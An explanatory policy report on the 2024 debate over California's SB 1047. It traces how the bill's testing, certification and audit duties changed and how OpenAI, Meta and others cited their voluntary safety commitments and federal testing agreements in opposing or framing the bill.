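# How AI companies used voluntary safety testing in the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047

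## What did SB 1047 require, and what testing had the companies already promised?

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required the developers of the largest AI models to write down how they would test those models for catastrophic risks, run the tests before release, hold back any model that remained too dangerous, certify to the state that they had complied, and hire an outside auditor to check. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

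The companies that the bill would have affected most already tested their models and had told governments that they would keep doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 and again around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Senator Wiener counted these commitments in the bill's favour, and on the day the Assembly passed it, his office quoted him as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A company could also conclude from the same commitments that the state had no need to legislate. To judge how far the companies argued that way, readers need to know exactly what they had promised and what the bill required on the day each of them wrote, because the legislature kept rewriting it.

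### Which models, and which harms

The bill's duties applied only to "covered models". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the form both houses passed, covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change both operation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

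No publicly known model met the bill's computing threshold in mid-2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The staff acknowledged that the threshold might be wrong, because a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day be capable of the harms in question, and models trained with 10^26 could prove harmless. The European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower. On the committee's figures, the safety tests that companies could describe in their letters that summer were therefore of models too small for the bill to cover.

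The bill's testing duties covered a narrow set of extreme outcomes, which it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. The testing duties did not cover bias, misinformation, privacy or job losses, which took up much of the wider argument about AI in 2024, unless they led to damage on this scale.

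### The duties in order

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP was a plan of tests and safeguards, and most of the developer's other duties depended on it. In the version of the bill that the Legislature passed, the SSP had to identify a procedure for evaluating whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to explain how that procedure dealt with changes that somebody might make after training, such as removing safeguards or connecting the model to new tools. It also had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown, and state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them.

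The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the SSP, review it every year, and publish it, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted copy.

Nothing in these provisions prescribed a particular test. The developer chose its own procedure, and the law would have judged the choice by a general standard, "reasonable care", which Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the developer's situation. (Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, so his overview is an advocate's account. On the points used here it matches the bill's text.) The final bill listed four considerations that would bear on whether a developer had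 met the standard:

- the quality of its SSP;
- how faithfully it had followed the SSP;
- whether the SSP was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers would have made one company's voluntary practices evidence of what a court could expect from its competitors.

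After training a model and before using it, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model remained available plus five years. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model. These requirements applied before any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company would have had to test a new model even if it used the model only internally.

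If the risk was still unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for those other purposes. This was the bill's strictest requirement because it would have taken the decision away from the company, at least in cases where a court could later agree that the risk had been unreasonable. The other testing rules produced information and left the decision to the company.

The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of the model's first use or release and every year afterwards while the model stayed in use. The statement had to include the outcome of the risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that the SSP would fall short even if the company followed it, and a description of what the signing officer had checked. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident,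 such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model).

The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would see unredacted material, assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, identify any violations, and sign a report. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version of the report. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something in it would face civil penalties.

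The Attorney General could sue over violations. For a first violation, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones 30 percent. But for breaches of the testing duties, the final text allowed these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action over inadequate precautions before harm occurs, remained possible mainly through court injunctions. Calvin described the bar for an injunction as "high but reachable", since California law reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

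The final bill required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from several bodies, including the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the federal body for voluntary model testing. The bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted it or where its requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.

### How the duties changed between March and August

That describes the final version of the bill. The version history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended texts between 20 March and 22 August. Before the final votes, amendments removed several of the provisions that had drawn the loudest complaints. Letters from June and late August are therefore about noticeably different versions of the bill.

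The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed the March text of the bill for a hearing on 2 April. Under that text, a developer's duties depended largely on whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause the listed harms and causing them would be significantly harder without such a model. A developer that could make the determination certified its grounds under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. A developer that could not had to adopt the safeguards and the SSP, test the model after training, and withhold it from release if an unreasonable risk remained.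 It also could not start training if the risk looked unreasonable in advance, a restriction that the final bill did not contain.

By 16 April the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". The April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on developers making the determination. The test stayed the same, but a company could now skip the determination and accept the full set of duties. A model could also qualify by comparison with another model that either manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt. It qualified if it would score lower than that model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability.

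The spring versions tied legal duties to voluntary practice more closely than the final bill did. A developer without the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices, including the testing procedures of companies with comparable models. The April text also treated a weakness in testing as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. Read literally, these provisions could have made one laboratory's voluntary test compulsory for another. The final bill required developers only to "consider" best practices and guidance.

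The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business association, objected to the exemption on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. It argued that a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but could learn them only by training it, and that this "perpetual catch-22" would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The objection about timing is fair. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted it, and called it confusing that the bill required an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. But CalChamber overstated the effect, because the April text let a developer train without the exemption as long as it had the safeguards and the SSP in place and saw no unreasonable risk.

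The committee responded by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write an SSP and test. In this June version, the SSP would have to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and name specific tests sufficient to give that assurance. Under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The committee also replaced the duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a prohibition, because refraining arguably meant only that the developer should try its best. Every developer would now have to certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would also issue guidance and accredit auditors. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before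 using or releasing a covered model.

None of the four companies appears in the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents for that hearing. The industry opponents listed are trade associations, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The companies sent their own letters later.

On 15 August Wiener announced the largest single set of changes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he had removed the perjury penalty, changed the legal standard and dropped the Frontier Model Division, and that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill, and a "statement of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General replaced the certification. Calvin pointed out that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply to the statement,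 so a dishonest one would have carried some legal risk even without the perjury clause.

The August amendments also let developers specify their tests later. Previously, a developer had to name its tests before training. Under the amended bill, it had to describe a testing procedure before training and record the specific tests and results before deployment. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to specify everything up front. The change was a partial concession to people who thought the science of testing was too young for tests to be fixed in advance. Anyone who raised that objection after mid-August was criticizing a bill that had already been amended to partly address it.

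Audits would now start in 2026 instead of 2028, but developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate to release a model. Civil penalties also became narrower. Earlier versions of the bill had limited orders such as a shutdown to cases of harm or imminent risk but had not limited fines in the same way, so a developer could have been fined for poor precautions alone.

Wiener said he believed these amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024). OpenAI's opposition became public only afterwards. Wiener's office replied to the company's letter on 21 August (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

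The table puts the versions and the letters side by side.

| Date in 2024 | Version or event | Testing, certification and audit | Letters about this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Senate text | Developer must decide before training whether it can make a positive safety determination; certification under penalty of perjury | CalChamber and other trade associations, for the 2 April hearing |
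| 16 April | Senate text | Determination becomes an optional limited duty exemption; no $100 million cost condition yet | |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1 | | |
| 5 June | Assembly text | Exemption remains, now on a reasonable assurance standard; $100 million condition in place | CalChamber's coalition |
| 20 June | Text after the 18 June committee hearing | Exemption abolished; reasonable assurance; annual certification under penalty of perjury; audits from 2028 | Meta and Google, late June |
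| 3 July | Text after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote of 2 July | Reasonable assurance, perjury penalty and Frontier Model Division all remain | Anthropic's first letter, 23 July |
| 19 and 22 August | Texts with the amendments of 15 August | Reasonable care; no Frontier Model Division; statement of compliance without the perjury penalty; annual audits from 2026 | OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's second letter, both 21 August |
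| 28 and 29 August | Assembly, then Senate, pass the final text | | |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill | | |

Senator Wiener's office reported the Assembly's vote as 49 to 15, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate's final vote, a day later, was 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

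### What the companies had promised

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first set of promises, which were voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included all four companies whose letters this report discusses. Eight more companies joined that September.

The commitment most relevant to SB 1047 was to red-team models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously or to get around their safeguards. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outside experts. The areas they agreed to test overlap heavily with the bill's critical harms: whether a model makes it easier to produce biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it can find or exploit weaknesses in software, what it can do with access to other tools and systems, and whether it can copy itself. They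 also included societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and to publish reports on significant new models that included the safety evaluations they had carried out.

Most of the document's promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already on the market in July 2023. It also set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release, so a company that red-teamed a model, found something alarming and released the model anyway would not obviously have broken the red-teaming commitment. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That clause is hard to reconcile with any claim that voluntary testing makes regulation unnecessary, because it suggests the signatories expected regulation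 to follow. It does not show whether they expected that regulation to come from a state.

A second set followed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first, again including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By coincidence, the California Senate passed SB 1047 the same day.

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk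 rested on the same idea, but under the Seoul commitments each company set its own thresholds and nobody outside could enforce them. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, so the deadline was still months away throughout the debate over SB 1047.

Three of the four companies had already published such a framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and set security and deployment safeguards for each. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. It promised to test for the dangerous capabilities of level 3 during training each time effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown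 fourfold. It also promised to pause if a model reached a level for which the company did not have the safeguards ready.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would score each risk from low to critical, before and after applying safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the model scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company planned to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective computing power.

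Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, then published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, along with early-warning tests meant to show when a model was approaching one. It was more tentative than the other two. Google DeepMind presented it as a first version and aimed to have it fully in operation by early 2025, so it was not yet due to be fully in operation when Google wrote about SB 1047 in June 2024.

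Meta tested its models and had signed both sets of commitments, but in the summer of 2024 it had no published frontier safety framework. It did not publish the one it had promised in Seoul until February 2025, after the veto. Outsiders could therefore compare the bill's SSP with Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's written rules for when to hold a model back, but Meta had published no such rules to compare.

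President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 later used, to report the training and their red-team test results to the federal government. It did not specify which tests to run or forbid any releases. As part of the same effort, the Commerce Department set up US AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to develop tests for advanced models and try them with companies that volunteered. US AISI could not demand access to a model or block its release. On 29 August 2024, the day of the California Senate's final vote, it announced formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after release. Any company that cited federal testing earlier that summer did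 so before such an agreement had been published. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

For the 2024 debate, it was enough that the companies had made these promises and that everyone involved knew about them. Whether the companies kept them, and what each of the bill's duties would have added to them, are separate questions.

### Four ways to argue from voluntary testing

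A company that already tests its models can use that testing in at least four arguments when a legislature proposes to make testing compulsory. The labels below are this report's own. Distinguishing the arguments matters because they do not all support the same side, and because a letter can mention testing without making any of them.

- The substitution argument is that a legal duty is unnecessary because the company already tests; a company would be making it if it told a legislator that it red-teams every major model before release, has promised the White House to go on doing so, and sees nothing for a statute to add.
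- The prematurity argument is that the science of testing is too unsettled to write into law; an example would be a company that described its own evaluations as early experiments and asked the state to wait until researchers agreed on which results show that a model is safe.
- The federal-venue argument is that companies are already arranging tests with the federal government, so a state should not require them; CalChamber (2024) came close in April when it said that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", although it was speaking of safety in general and not of testing.
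- The feasibility argument starts from the same fact as substitution and ends up supporting the bill, since a duty to do what companies do already is one they can bear; the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it in June when it called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

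## Did OpenAI say that its voluntary testing made the bill unnecessary?

OpenAI did not tell Senator Wiener in 2024 that its own testing made SB 1047 unnecessary. It opposed the bill mainly because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It also mentioned voluntary commitments in two short passages, one of which comes close to arguing that they made the bill unnecessary. In August 2025, less than a year after the veto, OpenAI was more explicit when it asked California to treat developers as having met the state's requirements if they had signed agreements elsewhere.

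### The case for federal authority

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to Senator Wiener on 21 August. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported on it the same day in *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (Bloomberg Law, 2024). Kwon seems to have read the bill as amended that month, since he mentioned the new Board of Frontier Models but not the abolished Frontier Model Division.

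He began by writing that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, above all the aim of making sure that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. But he argued that the stakes for American competitiveness and national security required regulation to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level".

The national security half of Kwon's argument begins with the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought federal agencies were best placed to manage these risks, and named the White House science office, the Commerce Department (including NIST and US AISI), the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies. He also worried that if states competed with the federal government for scarce experts, each agency would have fewer of them and policy would be weaker and more fragmented.

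Kwon had a point. To enforce SB 1047, California's Attorney General might have had to persuade a court that a developer had taken too little care to guard against, for example, a biological weapon. The federal government holds much of the knowledge needed to judge that, and some of it is secret. But the bill required less of the state than Kwon suggested, since it left the testing to developers and the yearly checks to private auditors. Wiener had also dropped the Frontier Model Division, which reduced the number of specialists California would need to hire. And the bill required developers to consider guidance from US AISI, which Kwon himself had listed as a competent agency.

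The competitiveness half is about California's economy and the race with China. Kwon warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. He also argued that a single set of federal policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws, would give developers certainty and help the United States lead on global standards. None of these arguments depends on whether OpenAI tests its models.

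To show that the federal government was acting, Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced a series of bills to regulate frontier models, and he named three that OpenAI supported. By his descriptions, the first would give congressional backing to US AISI, the second would widen access to AI research resources, and the third would fund AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or hold one back, which weakens OpenAI's argument that California should leave the matter to Congress.

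He suggested that states could still legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants.

### Two passages on voluntary commitments

The earlier passage is in the part on national security, directly after a list of international agreements that the Biden administration had joined. Kwon noted that the White House had secured voluntary commitments on "AI safety and evaluations" from leading laboratories, including OpenAI, in July 2023 and had later issued an executive order. He used the commitments as evidence that the federal government was already acting, and drew no conclusion from them about OpenAI's own tests.

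In the later passage, under the heading "Existing federal efforts to address AI risks and benefits", Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order the year before, and that the order "included a series of voluntary commitments". He said these provisions "reinforced our existing practices" and gave the industry a framework "to standardize and formalize safety efforts".

That account of the order is wrong. The White House's July 2023 fact sheet announcing the companies' promises, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said the administration was still developing an executive order. President Biden signed the order three months later. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, so a company cannot sign on to one.

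The order's main provision on company testing was also a legal duty. In the text of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any such tests they had already done on four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use;
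- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

Kwon had the sequence right in the earlier passage, so the later mistake was most likely loose drafting. It hurt OpenAI's case as much as it helped. It made the companies' promises look like federal provisions, but it also obscured the one binding federal measure on testing, which would have been better evidence for leaving the subject to the federal government. That measure did not last. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a new executive order revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kwon could not have known this would happen, although a president can always revoke a predecessor's order, and an election was due in November 2024.

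The best evidence that the two passages amount to the substitution argument is the phrase "reinforced our existing practices". It implies that OpenAI was behaving responsibly before anybody asked it to, and Kwon placed it first among the "existing federal efforts" that dealt with AI's risks. With no federal statute in force, a legislator who accepted his advice would have relied, for the time being, on the companies' promises and a duty to report.

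That follows from Kwon's argument, but he did not offer it as a reason. He asked for regulation, comparing AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates, and writing that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". A company that considered its own tests sufficient would have had no need to ask for regulation at any level. Nearly all of the letter would also remain without both passages on voluntary commitments, including its points about weapons, scarce experts, the patchwork of state laws, China and departing engineers. I therefore read the letter as an argument that regulation should be federal, with the voluntary commitments as supporting evidence that the federal government was ready to regulate.

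### What Kwon did not mention

OpenAI's letter contained almost no information about how the company tested its models. Kwon did not use the word "test" or mention the company's Preparedness Framework. He referred to "existing practices" without identifying them, and the phrase may not refer specifically to testing, since the White House commitments also covered matters such as information-sharing.

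He also did not mention the stronger of OpenAI's two sets of promises, in which it pledged at the Seoul summit to hold back models that were too risky. He cited the Seoul Declaration from the same summit, but that is an agreement between governments. Anyone arguing that voluntary practice already covered what the bill required would have had an obvious reason to cite OpenAI's own pledge.

Kwon also wrote little in the letter about the bill's testing duties. He mentioned the safety and security protocols once, listing them with the enforcement role of the Attorney General and the new Board as examples of national security provisions that California should not be writing. He did not object to anything that a protocol would have contained or call any particular test impossible, costly or unscientific. Nor did he argue that the science of evaluation was too young for a statute.

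### The replies

Wiener replied on the day he received the letter. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted him as saying that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is close to right. Kwon had objected to three provisions, but only because they put a state in charge. Wiener also said OpenAI had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", but Kwon's letter does not support this. Kwon had endorsed the intent of some provisions and did not say whether the company could carry them out.

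Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but he said it had not done so and doubted that it would. He cited data privacy, saying that if California had waited for Congress, its residents would have had no protection for their data. I think this is the best reply to Kwon's letter, because an argument for leaving a problem to Congress needs some reason to expect Congress to act.

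He answered the economic warning too. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving an office to another state would not have taken a developer out of its reach. (Refusing to release a model in California might have, which was the other half of Lofgren's warning, but it would have meant giving up a very large market.)

Wiener then used OpenAI's voluntary commitments to defend the bill. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quoted his statement, which called SB 1047 a reasonable bill that asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. This feasibility argument works well for the duty to test, since OpenAI could hardly call that duty unbearable after promising the White House to perform it. It works less well for the rest of the bill, because OpenAI had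 not promised anyone an annual outside audit or accepted that the Attorney General could sue it. Wiener's argument was also about how little the bill demanded, so it did not address Kwon's main point, which was about who should regulate.

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, replied more harshly. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) addressed their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. One copy is dated 22 August, and the web version, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), has the same text but is dated 23 August.

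In response to OpenAI's argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, they wrote that the federal efforts it cited were "not a substitute for SB 1047" because those efforts did not protect whistleblowers and did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. The second point is true of the executive order and the White House commitments, neither of which ruled out such a release. They also wrote that Congress had said outright that it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, but this overstates their source, a news report about one House leader, Steve Scalise. They noted that if Congress did act, its law could pre-empt California's.

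Saunders and Kokotajlo agreed with Wiener that OpenAI and other developers had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements, and they named the White House and Seoul promises. In their view, the bill differed mainly in that it would make developers show the public that they were keeping those promises and hold them to account if they were not. Unlike Wiener, they also concluded that by opposing requirements it claimed to follow already, OpenAI was "raising questions about the strength of those commitments". They cited past episodes to support their distrust, including an allegation that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its internal safety procedures.

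Their suspicion is understandable, but the letter alone is not enough to confirm it. A company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a state to enforce it, for instance because it fears inconsistent rules in other states or how a court might define reasonable care. OpenAI's opposition does show that it saw a difference between promising to test and being legally bound to test, since the bill would have added little burden if it had considered the two equivalent.

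An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with what it called a mischaracterization of its position. The company had some grounds for complaint about how the former employees treated what Kwon had written, since he had asked for federal regulation and they accused him of offering "excuses". But in its denial OpenAI did not address their point that the existing federal measures left a company free to release a dangerous model.

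### The agreements with US AISI

On 29 August 2024, a week after Kwon's letter, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that made the federal testing he had alluded to more definite. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to new models and provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. US AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. US AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start".

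NIST said the evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on the companies' voluntary commitments. It listed the two separately, which is further evidence against merging them, as Kwon did. The memoranda added another voluntary arrangement. Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not mention any requirement that a model pass an evaluation.

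Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models" on X the same day. In the post, which LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Agreement With US AI Safety Institute* reproduced, he added that "for many reasons, we think it's important that this happens at the national level." He did not give the reasons or mention California or SB 1047. Jackson took the remark as a dig at the bill. The state Senate was voting that day, so many readers must have taken it the same way, and that reading fits what Kwon had written eight days earlier.

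Taken literally, though, Altman's remark is compatible with SB 1047. "This" refers to pre-release testing by a government institute, and the bill gave California no such role. A developer could have let US AISI test its model, used the results in the risk assessment that the bill required, and satisfied both governments. The remark counts against the bill only if one also assumes that a state should not require testing that a federal body already carries out by agreement. Altman does not say this in his post, but Kwon comes close to saying it in his letter.

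The timing of OpenAI's agreement with US AISI proves little about whether the company wanted something to show California's legislators or governor. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) mentioned the coming vote in California. But PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) had reported on 1 August, four weeks before the vote, that Altman had publicly said his team was working with US AISI on an agreement for early access to its next model. Those talks could still have been connected to SB 1047, which had been before the legislature since February. Anthropic signed the same kind of memorandum just after telling the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so signing was evidently compatible with either view of the bill.

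### The letter of August 2025

OpenAI returned to the subject the following summer, when California was again considering rules for frontier models. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Governor Newsom and asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had done either of two things:

- signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can adopt to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models;
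- entered into "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency", such as CAISI, the renamed US AISI.

OpenAI was well placed to benefit. Lehane said that the company had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, and had announced that it intended to sign the European code. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request and described the code as one "which we also signed".

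Because Lehane joined the two conditions with "or," a developer could have met all of California's requirements by entering into the federal agreement alone. Unlike the European code, an agreement with CAISI need not rest on a binding statute, and the 2024 memoranda, the obvious model for one, were not binding. Lehane did not propose that the agency must have finished its tests, that the model must have done acceptably in them, or that anybody must publish the results. He also did not say what would happen if the developer later withdrew. A legislature could have added such conditions.

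Like Kwon, he wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, and he warned that state regulation would help Chinese competitors. He also argued, as Kwon had not, that national frameworks had the capacity for "safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is plausible for some weapons risks, and it supports sending the most sensitive tests to a federal agency. But it does not explain why a company that agrees to those tests should be excused from any duty a state might impose to publish a safety plan or report an incident, since neither requires secret knowledge.

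Lehane argued more explicitly than the 2024 letter did that a voluntary testing agreement could replace a state legal duty. Kwon wanted California to leave regulation to Washington, whereas Lehane would accept state requirements if a company could satisfy them by agreeing to be tested elsewhere. Lehane relied on outside frameworks and federal evaluators, and did not claim that OpenAI's internal tests were enough. His argument is not evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2024, because he was a different executive writing a year later, after the veto and under a different president.

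Lehane did not name a bill. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blogger writing as nomadsvagabonds concluded that he was targeting SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047. That inference is reasonable because SB 53 was then pending. The blogger also called Lehane's request a bid for a "safe harbor", a rule that treats a company as compliant if it meets a stated condition. Lehane did not use that term, but it fits his request. Wiener's office was then presenting SB 53 much as it had presented SB 1047, as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments" and holds every company to them.

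SB 53 became law. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking it by releasing a new coding model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". The federal alternative remained voluntary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists voluntary security frameworks for frontier models among the aims of an executive order of 2 June 2026. That September, Altman praised the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model as a "productive process", and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described that review as voluntary.

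## Why did Meta and Google say that mandatory testing was premature?

Meta told California's lawmakers in June 2024 that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests SB 1047 would require. Google also objected to the bill that month, but the parts of its letter that journalists reported are about innovation and do not mention testing. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 7 August, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI later quoted, made the fullest case that mandatory testing was premature. Wiener replied four days later.

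### Meta's letter

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote a five-page letter about the bill on 25 June. Until that month, companies like Meta and Google had mostly let trade associations speak for them, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). The version of the bill then in print, dated 20 June, required "reasonable assurance" and made developers name their tests before training.

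Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted his main objection to the testing duties, that there were "no existing benchmarks for the types of AI 'safety testing' that the bill contemplates". (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that different people can test different models and compare the results.) He wrote that industry and governments were still working out together which benchmarks and frameworks to use, and he accused the legislature of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

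His other main objection was about open-source models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and modify them. According to Korte and Gardiner, Sherman argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. He thought fear of liability would discourage them from releasing models openly, leaving startups with a handful of models to build on.

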